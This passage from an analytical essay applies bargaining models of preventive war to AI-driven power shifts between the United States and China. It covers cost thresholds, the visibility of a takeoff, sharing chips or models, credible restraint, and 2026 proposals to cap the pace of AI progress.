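Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when states are unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions, and that visible progress would reduce miscalculation. The averaged example supports this only partly. At least through the commitment problem, clarity helps when the cost of force is low but can do harm when it is high. At a cost of 5 percent, the uncertain government has reason to use force, because its limit is 10 percent. If it could learn which scenario was true, there is a 40 percent chance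 it would find that nothing was changing and keep the peace. At a cost of 20 percent, the uncertain government has no reason to fight, but there is a 20 percent chance it would learn that it faced the ten-year case, where its limit is 26 percent and it would have reason to fight.

### Waiting to learn more

Averaging also treats the decision as one a government must make today. RAND's summary, republished as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, says that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is.

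This rough calculation uses the same three scenarios and assumes that sabotage would destroy 5 percent of the stake and would work as well later as it does now. If the declining state waits for better evidence, it has a 40 percent chance of learning that it doesn't need to act, which saves up to 2 percent of the stake on average. In the other 60 percent of cases, it acts later and from a weaker position. Waiting is better if p would rise by less than about 3.5 points before the evidence arrived.

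Before a takeoff begins, p barely moves, so a state loses almost nothing by waiting. This fits Krainin's finding that an expected shift may cause war only after a delay. Once progress speeds up, the time available depends on the scenario. If military power followed AI capability immediately and k were 0.3, p would rise by 3.5 points in five or six weeks in the three-year case and in about nine days in the ten-year case.

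IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of how states might deter one another from building superintelligence, concludes that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. It says an algorithmic breakthrough could catch China off guard, but that this would be surprising given the fairly steady progress so far. The short windows in the illustration are consistent with this conclusion, because turning AI into weapons takes time, which gives a rival longer to react. But they suggest that a government relying on public model releases could learn of an acceleration too late.

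Waiting is also less attractive if sabotage is becoming harder. A developer that expected an attack might move its work to better protected sites or spread it across many data centres. The declining state would then have to act while sabotage could still succeed, even if it had little evidence about the speed of takeoff.

### Common errors

A shift in power is a change in a state's advantage. A state with 32 times its rival's effective compute may be far stronger, but if both sides expect the ratio to stay at 32, the weaker one gains nothing by fighting now instead of later. Setting p0 to an even contest instead of the leader's present position wrongly counts the leader's existing advantage as part of the shift. With k at 1 in the three-year case, this raises the cost limit from 15 percent to 30.

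Growth forecasts can also mislead, because they usually describe one company or the whole world, and power shifts between two states only if one grows faster than the other. A state whose capabilities grow tenfold can still be the declining state if its rival's grow a hundredfold.

Capability is also different from fielded power. Effective compute measures what went into developing an AI system, and a large gap in effective compute can produce a much smaller gap in useful work. Forethought cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI to run, each thinking four times as fast. That is 4,000 times as much thinking, although each copy would also be significantly more capable. Ignoring that gain in capability, an exponent of 1 for the amount of thinking would correspond to an exponent of about 0.6 for effective compute. The armed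 forces still have to field what the AI designs, and if that takes five years, the limit in the worked case falls from 11 percent to 2 percent.

Governments can make this last mistake themselves. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites Xiao's research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed the best human Go players. Xiao found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power, although AlphaGo was a private firm's program for playing a board game. A rival that interprets a new commercial model the same way may expect a large shift in military power before any army has used the model.

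## When a large shift can be prevented, compensated or slowed

The calculation takes the coming shift in power as given, but governments and companies can affect it by choosing whether to build data centres, whom to share their models with and how fast to let AI improve. A rising state that expects a large shift to provoke an attack has reason to avoid the shift or offset it.

### Deterring the investment itself

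*Known Unknowns*, a 2014 article by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, separates power shifts that come from economic growth from those that a state causes by investing in its armed forces. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro writes that growth could lead to preventive war if it shifted power fast enough, but that such cases are rare and most large, rapid shifts result from military investment. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, gives the example of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. Both economies were growing fast relative to the American one, but neither country built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never saw them as security threats.

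Military investments take time to pay off. A state that starts a nuclear programme may need many years to produce a weapon, and a rival that can see the programme can attack before then. In a simplified example, which is not Debs and Monteiro's own model, two equally strong states share a stake worth 100. The rising state could spend 5 on a weapons programme that, once finished, would raise its share from 50 to 80. A preventive war would destroy 20 and leave each side with 40 on average. If the rival sees the programme, it attacks, because 40 is better than the 20 it would get later. The rising state would then end up with 35 (40 minus the 5 it spent), less than the 50 it has without the programme, so it never starts one. Peace holds because the shift that would have caused the commitment problem doesn't happen.

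Secrecy changes this. If the rival attacks only when it has evidence, the programme is worth starting as long as the chance of detection is below about 62 percent. The rival can work this out too, so finding no evidence doesn't fully reassure it. It does better to attack than to wait if it thinks the chance of a hidden programme is above one in three. At that threshold, two out of three attacks would hit a state with no programme. If a preventive attack destroyed only 5, the threshold would fall to one in twelve, and eleven out of twelve attacks at that threshold would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against countries that aren't arming.

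Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which Kocher describes as an attempt to stop a nuclear programme that turned out not to exist. The political scientist David Lake objected that nearly everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, so it is hard to see what they were uncertain about. If Lake is right, more transparency could have helped only by changing the minds of people who already felt sure.

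AI fits the model imperfectly, partly because the same investment produces both commercial growth and military power. In the illustration, if the programme also earned the rising state more than 15 before the attack, even certain detection would not deter it. Companies also make most of the decisions. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that American firms currently seem more motivated and better able to develop powerful AI than the American government, so a threat against the government works only if the government can restrain the firms. The threat must also be credible. Mutual assured AI malfunction is an attempt to make it credible through sabotage, but where force would destroy too much, the rising state can invest openly and its rival will tolerate the result.

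### How much of a takeoff a rival can see

Kocher found the model reassuring about China and the United States. China had been a nuclear power since 1964, and the remaining route to a large shift in power was to build a navy that could operate worldwide, which would be easy to observe and would take decades to bring benefits.

Large data centres, like that navy, are visible to rivals and take time to build. Better software has neither property. Suppose chips and software contribute equally to today's tenfold annual growth in effective compute, so that the stock of chips grows about 3.2-fold a year. If software then improves fast enough to fit three years of today's overall progress into one, effective compute grows 1,000-fold that year. The stock of chips still grows 3.2-fold, so a rival that counted only chips would miss the acceleration.

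*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Secret cyberattacks add to the uncertainty, because a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems.

AI companies could make some of this progress visible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they report how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how its models' initial training had improved since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure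 of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR employee who thought the measure was much better than computing power alone, because a large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using chips more efficiently.

A foreign government has less reason than the public to rely on such figures. Even accurate figures cover only the models that a company discloses. *Demonstrating Restraint* explains that an adversary would also need to know that no other highly capable systems exist, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country to rule out secret data centres.

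In Debs and Monteiro's model, visibility preserves peace because the rising state foresees that investing would provoke an attack and chooses not to invest. Visibility would help less if an acceleration in AI progress took everyone by surprise. A researcher might find a much better algorithm without any government having decided to shift the balance of power, and a rival that learned of it would be reacting to a shift already under way. The rival would also have much less time to respond than the years it takes to build a bomb or a fleet.

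### Bargaining over power

If a rival might attack because it fears a rising state's future strength, the rising state could offer to give up some of that strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why states don't always do this. The model starts with two states that negotiate over a territory in each of two periods. One makes the offers, and the other accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war holds the whole territory from then on, and each side suffers a one-time loss from fighting.

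If the states can bargain only over territory, a large shift can cause war in the usual way. Suppose both states value the two periods equally and the rising state has a 40 percent chance of winning now. War follows if that chance will exceed 80 percent in the second period. The threshold is high because half of what is at stake arrives in the first period, so the rising state can offer a lot immediately.

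Chadefaux then adds a stock of military resources that determines each side's chance of winning. An offer now specifies how to divide the territory today and these resources for the next period. With this change, the states always reach a peaceful agreement, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been. The rising state limits its own future strength, so it doesn't have to promise to behave well later.

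This means that the states can choose pT, the rising state's later chance of winning, in the condition for breaking a bargain. In the earlier example, p was due to rise from 0.5 to 0.8 in a year, and fighting would destroy a tenth of the stake. If the declining state gets the best terms it could hope for, the bargain holds if p stops at about 0.64. The rising state would therefore have to give up about 16 of the 30 percentage points it expected to gain.

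Chadefaux's historical cases suggest that states do make such deals. After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States planned one "second to none" and had the economy to pay for it. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the two countries agreed with Japan, France and Italy to limit their fleets, and the United States destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, which France and West Germany formed with other countries in 1951, put the industries most important for war under a common authority that could monitor members and fine them. The authority could not physically enforce its decisions, but any sustained breach would have been an early warning of hostile intentions. The arrangement still allowed Germany's economy to grow, which the Treaty of Versailles had made much harder.

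There may have been more such bargains than the historical record suggests. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the French fleet at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Such restraint needs no treaty and leaves little trace. The rarity of preventive wars is therefore only weak evidence that large power shifts are safe.

### Sharing chips, models and profits

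Chips are the easiest AI resource to bargain over, because states can count, divide and ship them. In the worked case, the leader ends the year with about 32 times its rival's effective compute, and the bargain fails if force would destroy less than 11 percent of the stake. If the threat is sabotage that would destroy 5 percent, the ratio has to stay below about 10 for the bargain to survive. If the leader has five times as many chips as its rival, and better software accounts for the rest of the 32-fold lead, it would have to hand over about 27 percent of its chips to its rival to bring the ratio down to that level.

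Sending American chips to China would be a huge concession, and it would also weaken the United States relative to every other country and strengthen China against its neighbours. Chadefaux shows that a state may prefer war with one rival if the concessions needed to satisfy that rival would leave the state too weak against another. Domestic politics could also block the deal. In 1930, Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed a naval agreement that followed up the Washington treaty. Many right-wing politicians and army officers saw it as treason, and an attacker tried to assassinate him.

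A leader that shares its models loses nothing directly, since it keeps its own copies. As with a stolen model, the leader's advantage in chips would remain, so the ratio would be 5 instead of 32. Power would then shift by only about 3 points, too little to break the bargain unless force would destroy less than about 1 percent of the stake. But the gap would open again with the next improvement, so the leader would have to keep sharing, and its rival would have to believe that the leader wasn't hiding its best model. A state also can't take back a model that others have copied, whereas it can stop sending chips.

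Some capabilities may not be divisible. Chadefaux uses the example of a state's first nuclear weapon, where a single unit matters so much that any concession is either too small to reassure the rival or so large that the state making it now fears the rival. A model that could reliably disable an enemy's command systems might be similar. Knowledge and experience are also hard to give up, but Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because a state can usually offset them by reducing the material resources used with them. For example, a country with better AI researchers could agree to own fewer chips.

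Giving a rival state equity in AI companies, or some other claim on their profits, changes how the states divide the benefits but not their capabilities. If the leading state later gained a decisive advantage, it could cancel the rival's shares as easily as it could break any other promise. Dividends paid before the shift would compensate the rival, but they would be small if nearly all the profits came afterwards. Shares would protect the rival better if they came with assets that the leader couldn't easily seize.

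*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that computing power could serve as the asset that a third party would seize or destroy after an attack. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. The arrangement could last indefinitely, because the United States would not need the chips back to benefit from them. It would reassure a rival only if the United States could not win with the chips it kept at home.

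Bargaining over power becomes harder still when the same resources provide both benefits and capabilities. Money can buy hospitals or missiles, and a country may refuse to slow its economy just to calm its neighbours. Chadefaux shows that war can then occur if the states value the future differently, because a rising state that cares mostly about the present won't give up much today and a patient declining state will fight to avoid a poor future. Autocracies may be more patient than democracies, which would make a rising democracy and a declining autocracy the most dangerous pair. An American takeoff that left China behind would match that description, though Chadefaux warns that nobody can directly observe how much states value the future.

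### Whether the United States could promise restraint

The leader could also keep its capabilities and try to convince others that it wouldn't abuse them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could credibly commit not to threaten other countries' survival after gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In their model, the leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival doesn't. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If the rival doesn't, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

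One possible signal of good intentions is a public promise that carries a penalty if broken. An aggressive leader would keep the promise only if the penalty were at least as large as the gain from domination, which is a hard condition to meet when that gain may be control over the world. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state with a decisive advantage would care less about its reputation abroad. Spending money up front to prove good intentions works even worse. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it would be just as willing to spend it.

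Intentions can also change. A rival may trust the current president and still worry about the next one, or expect anyone with that much power to become more aggressive. Building restraint into the AI systems themselves would avoid relying on leaders' intentions, but developers can't yet reliably make models refuse certain requests. They would also have to ensure that each model refused to help build a successor without the same limits. Even a model that did only ordinary research could make discoveries that people used to build weapons.

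More conventional measures include appointing officials with a record of respecting sovereignty and giving Congress more control over first strikes. One earlier bill might not have covered a fast attack carried out by machines, because it defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. Some measures could also backfire, since a rival might conclude from new rules for secret AI weapons that such weapons were close.

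Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is very difficult if a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Rivals are unlikely to be that sure, and a small amount of trust can matter a lot when the expected shift is near the threshold for breaking a bargain. In the earlier example, a rival's doubts about the technology and about who would get it reduced a 50-point shift to an expected 12.5 points. If force would destroy a tenth of the stake, the threshold for patient states is about 11 points, so the bargain would still break. It would hold if the rival also saw a one-in-eight chance that the leader would leave the existing division alone, because the expected shift would fall to just under 11 points. If the rival expected to catch up within a few years, it might need reassurance only until then.

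### Whether a state would attack

RAND's estimate of the risk is lower than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, partly because they would count different things as an attack. A cyberattack on a training run carries very different risks from a missile strike on a data centre.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a superpower is unlikely to fight a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, but it also gives reasons to expect an attack. States have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, and the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid an unfavourable shift in power. The paper suggests that an attack would be most likely if it became clear that the rival's leading AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion.

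In Chadefaux's account of the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers avoided fighting by negotiating over the missiles themselves, which would have sharply improved the Soviet Union's bargaining position once they were operational. A similar deal over a software advance would be harder because, unlike the missiles, it isn't visible, countable or easy to remove.

A state could also start a preventive war without deciding to attack an AI programme itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. A government that already had a reason to fight over the island might give more weight to the chips if it expected to fall behind in AI. The bargaining condition is therefore more useful for explaining how an existing dispute could lead to war than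 for predicting an attack where no dispute existed.

### Proposals to limit the pace

In late 2026 some of the companies leading the AI race proposed limits on it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles, that these limits should evolve and that progress beyond each successive threshold should require proof of sufficient safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A threshold that moves up whenever a company can show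 sufficient safeguards does restrain progress, but how much depends on how strict the test for safeguards is.

The proposed metric is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. A perplexity of eight means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Pachocki had suggested it as a shared metric a week earlier. Under this plan, companies would adopt common limits, and each would pledge not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

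Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity is a poor basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. Such a limit would serve a rival government badly, because the published number could stay the same while the capabilities that mattered most kept growing.

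Both companies' plans depend on voluntary pledges. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, and it would bind American developers but not Chinese ones.

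### Capping the pace and capping the gap

In the bargaining condition, w·pT − p0 > d/(1 − d), a limit on AI progress mainly changes pT, the later balance of power. For a given lead, slower progress means a smaller ratio of effective compute between the two states, and so a smaller shift in power. Slower economic growth would also lower w, the later share of value, which makes a bargain easier to keep. The limit doesn't change p0, the present balance, or d, the cost of force.

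The table compares different limits in the worked case, where the leader is half a year ahead, k is 0.3 and the shift takes one year. All the results are illustrative.

| Limit | Leader's effective compute relative to its rival's after a year | Declining state | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with 1,000-fold growth on both sides | 32 times | Follower | 11 percent |
| Both grow 100-fold a year at most | 10 times | Follower | 5 percent |
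| Both grow tenfold a year at most | 3.2 times, as today | Neither | The bargain never breaks |
| The gap stays at today's ratio, at any pace | 3.2 times | Neither | The bargain never breaks |
| Both stop at the same ceiling | Equal | Leader | 6 percent |
| Only the leader is limited to tenfold, and the follower grows 100-fold | 0.32 times | Leader | 13 percent |

A cap on both sides' pace still lets a long lead turn into a large advantage. If the leader were a full year ahead instead of half a year, a limit of 100-fold growth would leave the cost limit at 9 percent instead of 5. A cap on the gap between the two sides would prevent the shift at any speed, but it would not give people more time to check that AI was safe, which is the reason OpenAI and Anthropic give for wanting limits. It would also be awkward to run, because the leader would have to share its advances or wait whenever the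 follower fell behind, so the follower could slow the leader by slowing itself.

A common ceiling shifts power towards the follower, even though the same limit applies to both sides. The leader reaches the ceiling first and loses its current advantage as its rival catches up. A government in that position would probably leave the agreement before it considered an attack. Compensating the leader for its lost advantage would reduce the problem. Limiting only one country can cause a larger shift if its rival continues to accelerate, as the last row shows.

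Narrowing the gap can also encourage racing. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, racing is most tempting when the two sides are nearly equal, even though it carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the gap is wide, the leader may pause because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, but the follower may still race to overtake it. The gap that best eases the commitment problem may therefore not be the best one for a pause, unless both governments fear losing control of AI more than losing the race.

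### What the United States and China have agreed

A cap covering both the United States and China would need an agreement between them, and their 2026 talks did not produce one. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help one government explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack.

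Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

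Human involvement in military decisions could reduce the risk of accidental war, but it would not stop either state from pulling ahead. The two governments have not announced any limit on the pace of AI progress or on the gap between them, or any way to verify such limits.
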